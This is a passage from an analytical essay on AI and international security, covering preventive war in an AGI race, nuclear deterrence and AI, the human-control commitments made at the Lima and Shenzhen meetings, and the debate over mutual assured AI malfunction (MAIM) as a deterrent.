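The last of these covers excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as war, so it includes the bad peace that Fearon describes. By their analysis, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first state's lead to last.

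Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios in which such pressure could lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. These are judgements about hypothetical cases, and other analysts disagree. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette at the low end of the range of opinion on the risk of preventive conflict and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

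The stronger state would be the more likely attacker because even a state with a monopoly is declining if its rival is catching up, and it would probably win a war now. Suppose its chance of victory falls from 0.9 to 0.5, with the other numbers as in the first example. War now is worth 1.7 to it and peace at most 1.4, so it attacks. A state whose chance falls by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.1, gets 0.9 from war and up to 1 from peace. It has less to gain from fighting because it might well lose.

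However, the weaker state stays at peace only if the rising state concedes at least 0.9 of today's prize. A government on its way to dominance may see no reason to concede that much, and its rival could then attack. In the model, peace therefore requires large concessions when the rising state is most confident.

### When states struck and when they held back

The best-known preventive strike on a nuclear programme fits the theory well. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq and that was not yet operating. Israel was widely believed to be the only state in the region with nuclear weapons, so it was protecting a monopoly. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. The UN Security Council condemned the attack in Resolution 487 but imposed no sanctions.

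Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspection of the reactor, but Israel did not believe that this would stop Iraq from building a bomb. An institution was in place, but it didn't give the threatened state a guarantee it trusted.

Whether the strike worked is less clear. It destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then built a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack made a hesitant Iraqi effort more determined. If she is right, Israel delayed one route to a bomb but pushed Iraq towards another that was harder to monitor.

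Between 1945 and 1949, the United States had a nuclear monopoly and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb, most probably in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. NSC-68, an American policy paper of 1950, considered a preventive war while the United States was still well ahead. It concluded that atomic strikes alone would probably not force a Soviet surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said Americans would find such a war repugnant.

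Washington had more warning in China's case. In 1963, President Kennedy had an envoy ask Soviet leaders about action against the Chinese programme, but they showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify great political damage or military risks. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb in October.

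American leaders held back from attacking the Soviet Union because they expected an attack to fail with terrible losses, and from attacking China because they expected a Chinese bomb to matter less than a war. Iraq was a much weaker target, as was Syria, where Israel destroyed a reactor in 2007. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons today, so history supports Burdette and Demelash's view that open war over AI is unlikely. History is less reassuring about hidden attacks, and not reassuring at all if leaders come to believe that AI will matter far more than China's first bomb did.

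The First World War is the main warning that fear of a rival's growing power can contribute to war. German leaders feared that Russia was becoming stronger, and once it had, no one could have enforced a Russian promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. Yet Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since the Germans apparently hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks it made them willing to run a greater risk in a crisis that had other causes. AI could have a similar effect in a dispute over Taiwan by convincing one side that waiting would leave it in a worse position.

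### Beliefs and the three ways to avert attack

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller considers leaders' beliefs about AGI more important for stability than the facts, so he advises the leading state not to oversell its military potential to an anxious rival. But he concedes that the American government has little influence on those beliefs compared with companies that attract investment by making large claims.

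Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma here for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AI will transform the world may make them more willing to attack, but keeping quiet means gambling that AI will somehow bring stability when it arrives. Silence seems the worse choice, because leaders who don't expect much from AI have no reason to negotiate limits on it. Advisers who speak up can explain how uncertain a decisive advantage is, and that uncertainty is a reason not to attack.

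Mueller expects a war over AI only if AI gives a government a motive to attack and deterrence then fails. He groups the ways to deter preventive attacks into three strategies, each of which changes a different number in the worked example.

"Protect and preempt" makes an attack less likely to succeed. A state can conceal, harden or defend its AI facilities, or spread the work over many sites. In the example, the declining state would no longer choose to attack if its present chance of success fell from 0.7 to below 0.6. But the defender must spend money and accept slower progress in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. The strategy can also include striking first at a rival's means of attack, which could start the war it is meant to prevent.

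"Threaten and respond" discourages attacks by threatening retaliation. The retaliation has to go beyond equivalent damage to the attacker's AI industry, because a state that is losing the race would willingly sacrifice that industry to cripple a stronger one. Nuclear and conventional forces probably deter large attacks already. They are less effective against small attacks, since few would believe in a nuclear response to a damaged power transformer, and against covert attacks, since a government can't punish an attacker it hasn't identified. An explicit red line makes a threat more credible but also shows the opponent how far it can safely go.

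"Reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive. Mueller cites Japan, whose leaders launched a disastrous war in 1941 because they found the alternative intolerable. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they were about to lose the race decisively. Possible rewards include technology exchange and joint development. He recommends benefits that continue only as long as the other side behaves well, because a state that has already received the whole reward has less reason to keep the bargain.

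These strategies can undermine each other. A state might reassure its rival by leaving its data centres open to attack, but then it can't also protect them. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it more capable. Mueller therefore favours measures that advance one strategy without undermining another, such as spare capacity and better methods for tracing attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this into a plan for deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Burdette and Demelash, quoted by Clark, similarly recommend dispersing and hardening data centres.

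The worked example shows that resilience lowers the chance that an attack succeeds but does not improve the peace that the declining state expects. If its government still fears what peace will bring, it will keep looking for another way to stop its rival.

### How a leading state could reassure others

Patell and Guest propose that the United States improve that expectation through a strategy of restraint, under which it would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI made that easy. To the objection that this benefits rivals, they reply that the United States would gain too, because restraint would reduce the risk of a ruinous war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some ability to win a nuclear war.

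They admit that restraint would probably fail to reassure an adversary that was certain of the worst. But an adversary may doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Suppose a government puts the chance of each at one half, given that the ones before it are true. It then sees a one in eight chance that the United States will soon gain such an advantage and use it this way. If American restraint reduces the last of the three chances to one fifth, the overall chance falls to one in 20. That could be enough to prevent a war, even though the adversary would still not trust the United States. An adversary that expects to catch up also needs reassurance only until it does.

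Two problems make such promises hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem, is that a state's good behaviour today reveals little about how it will act when nobody can restrain it, and penalties that seem severe now may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. The second, which they call the "type shift" problem, is that the state's intentions may change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

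Public promises therefore achieve little on their own. A government can stake its reputation on a pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, which scholars call tying hands. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other states could not punish a country that had a decisive advantage. An aggressive government could make the same pledge, wait until it was dominant and then ignore it.

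Measures that change what the United States is able to do are more promising. Patell and Guest call actions of this kind foreclosure guarantees if they would make it very hard or impossible to threaten a rival's survival afterwards. Among the steps that could begin without major technical breakthroughs, they consider:

- diplomacy
- writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave
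- hardware mechanisms that keep AI from having certain capabilities
- rules on personnel, internal use of AI and war powers

They treat other ideas, such as escrow mechanisms and systems that degrade automatically, as speculative, partly because the required technology does not yet exist.

The weakness of the more practical of these steps is that a government that can write a rule into a model or a law can usually rewrite it, and foreign officials would need a way to check that it had not. Such rules are therefore useful mainly as one layer among several, which is how Patell and Guest propose to use them. In the worked example, they would matter only if they made the rising state lose more than 0.2 by breaking its promise.

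Private companies build the strongest American AI systems, but the government can buy access to them, and adversaries may assume that it already controls them. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. Restraint would therefore have to cover what companies provide to the government, and adversaries would have to believe that it did.

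Restraint, as Patell and Guest define it, covers only threats to a country's survival. It would not rule out a limited American strike on a Chinese data centre to keep an AGI monopoly, the kind of attack Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely. To remove the temptation to strike, China would have to reassure the United States as well, for instance by accepting limits on how far or how fast it catches up. China would have little reason to do so unless the United States also accepted limits.

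## Nuclear deterrence and military decisions

A state with a secure nuclear arsenal depends less on its rival's promises, because it can retaliate against an attack that threatens its survival however strong the rival becomes. But the arsenal protects the state only if enough of it would survive a surprise attack. AI could make nuclear weapons easier to find and destroy, and could take over part of the decision to use them.

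### How second-strike capability deters attack

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's cities. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, agrees with the strategist Thomas Schelling that the end of this requirement was the core of the nuclear revolution. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

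Major war remains possible. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can therefore prevail. For example, AGI might make Chinese missile strikes on American forces more effective at the start of an attack on Taiwan, but the United States could still raise the nuclear risk after losing the opening battles.

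AI might weaken second-strike capability in several ways:

- Better sensors and data analysis could find submarines and mobile missile launchers.
- Better missile defence could stop the weapons that survive a first strike.
- Intruders in command systems could keep an order to retaliate from getting through.

### Fearon's case that deterrence will last

Fearon argues that AGI would undo the nuclear revolution only if it made possible either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence, and he expects neither. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. He cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many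 sensors may be beyond any computer, and that the defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys.

The defender can also disconnect command systems from outside networks and protect radio orders with encryption and printed tables of random codes. Even a successful intrusion would probably disable the arsenal only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. If AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, respectively, an idea that Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

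A missile defence would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably and are mixed with decoys. Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defence, has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. Another state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon doubts that anything short of near-universal mind control could guarantee protection against all these threats.

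Fearon's argument is persuasive about where the contest would end, but the transition could be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign port could explode by accident or fall into the wrong hands. He accepts that states might race to restore their deterrents and that this would bring its own risks. A state's politics and military bureaucracy would also affect how quickly it responds, so it could be vulnerable for a while even if good countermeasures exist.

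### The case that hiding is already getting harder

Nuclear arsenals could become easier to destroy even without AGI. Mobile launchers and submarines survive because attackers lose track of them, and better sensors shorten the time they go unseen. Suppose a launcher can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction and a satellite spots it once an hour. By the next pass, it could be anywhere in an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If satellites pass every six minutes, the area shrinks a hundredfold, to about 79 square kilometres. To search this often, an attacker needs more satellites, and software that can read the images as fast as they arrive.

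A first strike and a missile defence can also work together. Fearon considers them separately and asks whether either could be close to perfect. But if a strike destroys most of an arsenal, the defence only has to stop the few missiles that remain. The two together might therefore prevent retaliation even if neither could alone, especially against a country with few weapons.

However, finding a mobile launcher is easier than hitting it. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and by then the launcher can be 25 kilometres from where the satellite detected it. The attacker would have to track it until impact or strike from much closer. The launcher can also hide in a tunnel or among decoys, and submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar. Better sensing therefore seriously threatens small or poorly dispersed arsenals, but it is not enough by itself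 for a reliable strike on a large and varied one.

### What a 99 percent strike leaves behind

A disarming strike requires a very high success rate against each warhead. An attacker that targets 200 warheads, with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, would leave two intact on average. The chance of destroying all 200 would be about 13 percent (0.99^200). Raising that chance to 90 percent would require a success rate of about 99.95 percent per warhead.

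Other assumptions give very different results:

| Attack | Average number of warheads left to hit back | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 warheads, 99% chance of destroying each | 2 | 13% |
| The same, with a defence that stops 90% of the survivors | 0.2 | 82% |
| 20 warheads, 99% chance of destroying each | 0.2 | 82% |
| 200 warheads on ten submarines, 99% chance of sinking each | 2 | 90% |
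| 200 warheads that one cyberattack has a 99% chance of disabling | 2 | 99% |

An 82 percent chance of complete success leaves almost a one in five chance that at least one warhead gets through, which could destroy a city. Few aims would be worth that risk, and the attacker could not be sure that the 99 percent figure was right.

The submarines and the cyberattack are examples of correlated failures, in which many weapons are lost or saved together. The average number of survivors is still two, but the attacker is much more likely to destroy every weapon, and many more survive if the attack fails. One escaped submarine would carry 20 warheads, and a failed cyberattack would leave all 200. An attacker who trusted the 99 percent figure would find such an attack far more tempting. Intrusion into command systems may be a greater threat than better sensors, because a single flaw could affect every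 weapon.

Correlated errors can also ruin an attack. A decoy that fools the attacker's software in one place may fool it everywhere, and the attacker may not discover this until the strike is under way. Defenders can guard against correlated losses by spreading their warheads across submarines, trucks and aircraft that don't share the same communications.

### How a mistaken fear can start a war

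Fearon thinks a planned attack is unlikely even if AGI improves its chances of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side considers striking because it fears the other is about to attack.

Suppose a government expects to lose 90 if it strikes first, 100 if its rival does and nothing if neither does. It gains by striking only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 90 percent. Then its advisers report that the rival's AI has located most of its launchers. Whether or not the report is true, the government now expects to lose 180 if the rival strikes first, because it believes it could hardly retaliate. If its other estimates stay the same, the threshold for striking falls to 50 percent. The rival can work this out too, which gives it more reason to fear an attack and to consider striking first.

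Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already penetrated its systems, so both sides could expect to win. Fearon sees a possible benefit if both sides merely suspect such intrusions, because neither could then be confident that a complex operation would work. Such suspicion may discourage a conventional offensive, but a government that suspects a flaw in its nuclear command system may feel that it must act before it loses the ability to retaliate.

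### Less time to decide

A government that fears a disarming strike can prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, before the incoming missiles land. This makes its weapons harder to destroy on the ground, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide and makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) says that AI can improve strategic warning and speed up decisions, but can also create new vulnerabilities and increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation. If officers need ten minutes to judge whether an alarm is real and software cuts this to two, a president gains eight minutes to decide. That gain disappears if the rival uses AI to attack faster, or if commanders use the time saved to demand an earlier decision.

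Governments might also automate the launch decision itself. Rendall and colleagues recall the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. They suggest that automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

AI might make more rational decisions than frightened officials, but it might also miss things that people grasp intuitively. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's argument that during the Cuban missile crisis, an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy could also manipulate the AI, and officials could trust it too much. Keeping a person in charge does not remove these dangers if that person has two minutes to approve a recommendation and no other source of information.

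### The written commitments on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, where they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence in developing military AI. Both governments published the nuclear commitment in almost the same words, in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described it as the first such statement by the two countries.

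*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) traces the idea to a joint document that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in 2022. That document went further than the Lima statement by promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Lima statement covers only the decision, so a president could comply with it while relying entirely on an AI's warning and choosing from a list of options the AI had written.

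Other nuclear powers have made similar commitments. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. It also explains that a weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot attack a target until a person selects and authorises it, while a weapon with a human "on the loop" can attack without approval, though a person can stop it.

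Governments have not agreed on these definitions. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI that would go well beyond nuclear weapons. He referred to AI as "SI", short for "super intelligence". Both leaders had agreed in September to use that term, according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

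Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he mentioned only the launch of major military operations. A rule for any military decision would apply to a defence system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, while a rule only for launching major operations might allow AI to choose every target once a general had approved the campaign.

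China's published account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes neither leader on military AI. According to the state news agency, Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's remark, although it reported that the two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for their relations.

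The two accounts are compatible, since Xi could have accepted the rule in private, but Bessent may also have turned a general remark into a specific commitment. The United States had apparently not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared shortly after the summit. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The evidence for a shared commitment is therefore much weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

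### What other states could check

Governments can read each other's laws and military doctrines, but they can't easily check whether foreign armed forces follow rules on AI. The US Congress, for example, has made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Inspectors checking compliance could learn how to disable the nuclear command system, and the inspected country could change the software after they left. In a conventional war, investigators might recover a drone but still be unable to tell whether a person had approved its target.

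*Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) acknowledges that international limits on AI in this field are difficult to verify and recommends that states manage the risks by limiting themselves. This is fairly realistic, because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. The incentive to limit automation is weakest for a government that expects an attack to kill its leaders or destroy its weapons before anyone can give an order. Making arsenals and communications more likely to survive an attack would give such a government less reason to automate, even if no other state could inspect its command system.

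## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each state threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, and refrains from making its own because it expects rivals to sabotage it. The threat is to act before a rival's project succeeds, because success might leave nobody able to retaliate.

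### The threat and its ladder

The main states making these threats would be the United States and China. Each would limit its own most dangerous projects and threaten to sabotage the other's. Each has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence, because the rival might control it and dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that loss of control would worry even the rival's allies.

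The responses form a ladder. Espionage comes first, followed by covert sabotage that slows or spoils the training of a model, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres. At the top are wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), explains that a ladder gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but Abecassis speaks for himself.)

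Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the world is already close to this situation. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is already the job of intelligence agencies and cyber commands, so they don't need a new doctrine to get involved.

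MAIM is also a recommendation that states keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage by one another, even when technology makes it possible to protect the projects.

### Four premises and the nuclear comparison

MAIM depends on four premises:

- Rivals can see a dash for dominance while there is still time to act.
- They can stop it.
- They will pay the price of stopping it.
- Both sides know what would trigger a response.

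Nuclear deterrence meets the equivalent conditions fairly well. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger, and the victim can see it coming and tell who launched it. Enough weapons would survive to retaliate, and they would almost certainly reach their targets. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that deterrence by sabotage lacks a clear trigger, visibility, clear attribution and mutual understanding, and that the other three features are uncertain.

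*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the nuclear case, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is what the attacker loses by striking, whether or not the strike succeeds. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must exceed about 122 when the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, but 9,100 when the chance is 10 percent. For the AGI race, the paper assumes that a winner that controls its AI dominates the loser completely, so it need not fear retaliation. Fearon would reject that assumption, since he expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. If the assumption is correct, a threat can work only before the race ends, which is when MAIM would apply it.

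Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison with nuclear deterrence a poor test of MAIM, because MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation. A saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. It doesn't need to be identified either, since a government that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it doesn't know who would carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

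This reply addresses survival and attribution but makes the other premises harder to satisfy. A government considering sabotage has to judge what a project will become, whereas one that retaliates is responding to an attack that has already happened. The comparison with Iran is also limited because Iran, like Iraq in 1981, could not respond with nuclear weapons.

### Seeing a project from outside

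In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. A state could conceal a data centre or spread training over many sites. Even if it worked in the open, a rival might misjudge what its models could do. Abecassis points out that developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Further training and added tools can then make a finished model considerably more capable, and a foreign government has to follow all this through spies.

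Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one, but it gets inspections only after the threat has worked. To get inspections without first seeing a violation, the state might have to threaten harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, and the target would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

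Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to rely at first on what each state can find out by itself and later on international verification. This avoids the circularity as long as spies can learn enough, which is plausible while companies' security is poor. States therefore have to agree on inspections before that security improves.

### Choosing a trigger

Hendrycks and his co-authors favour an "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, in which AI does AI research and development fully autonomously. Ordinary research with AI assistance would not count. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, which he expects to take months and to be visible from outside.

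Abecassis considers this the last moment at which anyone could react, and thinks it leaves almost no margin for error. He also fears "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, AI might do 30 percent of a laboratory's research this year, 55 percent next year and 80 percent the year after. The laboratory would clearly be moving toward full automation, but its rival would struggle to say which year's increase justified a war.

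Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, not days or weeks. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

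Vague red lines can deter, but both governments would at least notice a cyberattack that blacked out a country. Progress in automating research may produce no such obvious event, so a rival would have to guess both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it.

Abecassis would therefore move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute needed for frontier AI. These are easier to monitor, but a line there would forbid activities that governments now consider legitimate and would postpone some of AI's benefits. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage a rival that tried to build a large underground data centre, which would be a narrower trigger and a visible one.

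### Would sabotage stop a project?

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and can return to an earlier copy. Abecassis cites the famous computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium but probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Owners can also rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

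The threat of sabotage deters a government only if sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a government, a project costs 10, and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping it for good. The project still has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the government goes ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

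The saboteur could make up for succeeding only 80 percent of the time by threatening further damage. In this example, it would have to inflict more than 12.5 in extra damage each time the sabotage succeeded, perhaps by attacking other parts of the economy. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, whereas deterrence by denial only makes the forbidden act less likely to succeed. Abecassis expects MAIM to need punishment because the prize is so large, but warns that punishment carries a much higher risk of escalation.

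Delay may nevertheless be enough for a state that is only slightly behind. If China trails by about seven months, six months of successful sabotage would nearly close the gap, provided the United States did not slow Chinese projects in return. Hendrycks and Khoja also see value in sabotage that fails to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. The last benefit is doubtful, because a country that fears an attack will protect itself whether or not it seeks dominance.

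### The price of carrying out the threat

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI projects can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they were unsure that sabotage would work. The United States could increase that doubt by hiding and protecting its AI projects, and could also promise massive retaliation.

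Leaders may also not see the danger in time. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless activity. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government would be most likely to take such a risk again if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

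Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard the bid for dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. Rehman and his co-authors call the threat "unilateral and coercive". The attacking government could see its sabotage as self-defence while the victim sees the same attack as coercion, which is a reason to expect the victim to retaliate.

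Delaney (2025) reviewed the debate in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* and estimated three probabilities. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. These are one analyst's guesses, and adding ten points to each would raise the result to 39 percent. The estimates also depend on each other, as he acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

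### When only missile strikes remain

MAIM's dependence on weak security is a serious problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect companies and governments to protect AI projects much better as the stakes rise, perhaps with the help of AIs that find and fix software flaws. Better surveillance could also make covert sabotage harder. If the milder forms of sabotage stopped working, a state that wanted to stop a rival would have only missiles left. If it wrongly believed that a particular data centre was training the most advanced AI so far, its attempt to uphold deterrence could start a nuclear war. A single frightened state with no alternative could cause this, even if most states still had other options.

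Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists two further steps for people who want MAIM to work. Companies could build data centres far from cities and military sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Remote sites would make escalation less likely with little downside for anyone else. Weak cybersecurity is harder to justify, because thieves and terrorists could exploit the same flaws as a rival government. It therefore conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

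Even without hardening, MAIM would probably not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which would leave saboteurs without a clear target. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat MAIM as temporary, and hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race also risks nuclear war and they can't tell which danger is greater. Delaying AI development would give researchers more time to make AI safe. But if states used that time to train AI to prevail over their rivals, the training might encourage AI to seek power.

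### Restraint and resilience as an alternative

Rehman and his co-authors warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. They added that states would have a reason to hurry, because one that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, whether or not states adopt MAIM. Any such race would create fear, but a doctrine of preparing attacks in advance could still make armed forces quicker to act on it. RAND researchers have proposed a different way to keep the peace.

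After that reply, Mazarr returned to the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single advance would give one country complete control. Under his alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and make its AI industry and society harder to damage. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent.

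Frelinger and Mueller's resilience plan likewise does not try to restrict the pace of AI. Both plans suit a gradual shift in the balance of power. If AI shifts the balance quickly, the commitment problem returns, and Mazarr accepts that leaders who expect a sudden shift might still attack.

### A substitute for an agreement, or a way to one

The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, since a state can threaten sabotage on its own. But a state can't expect its rival to stop racing if it doesn't stop too. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while accelerating its own. The threat therefore has to come with a promise to restrain one's own projects, and once both sides have made that promise, they have the beginnings of an agreement.

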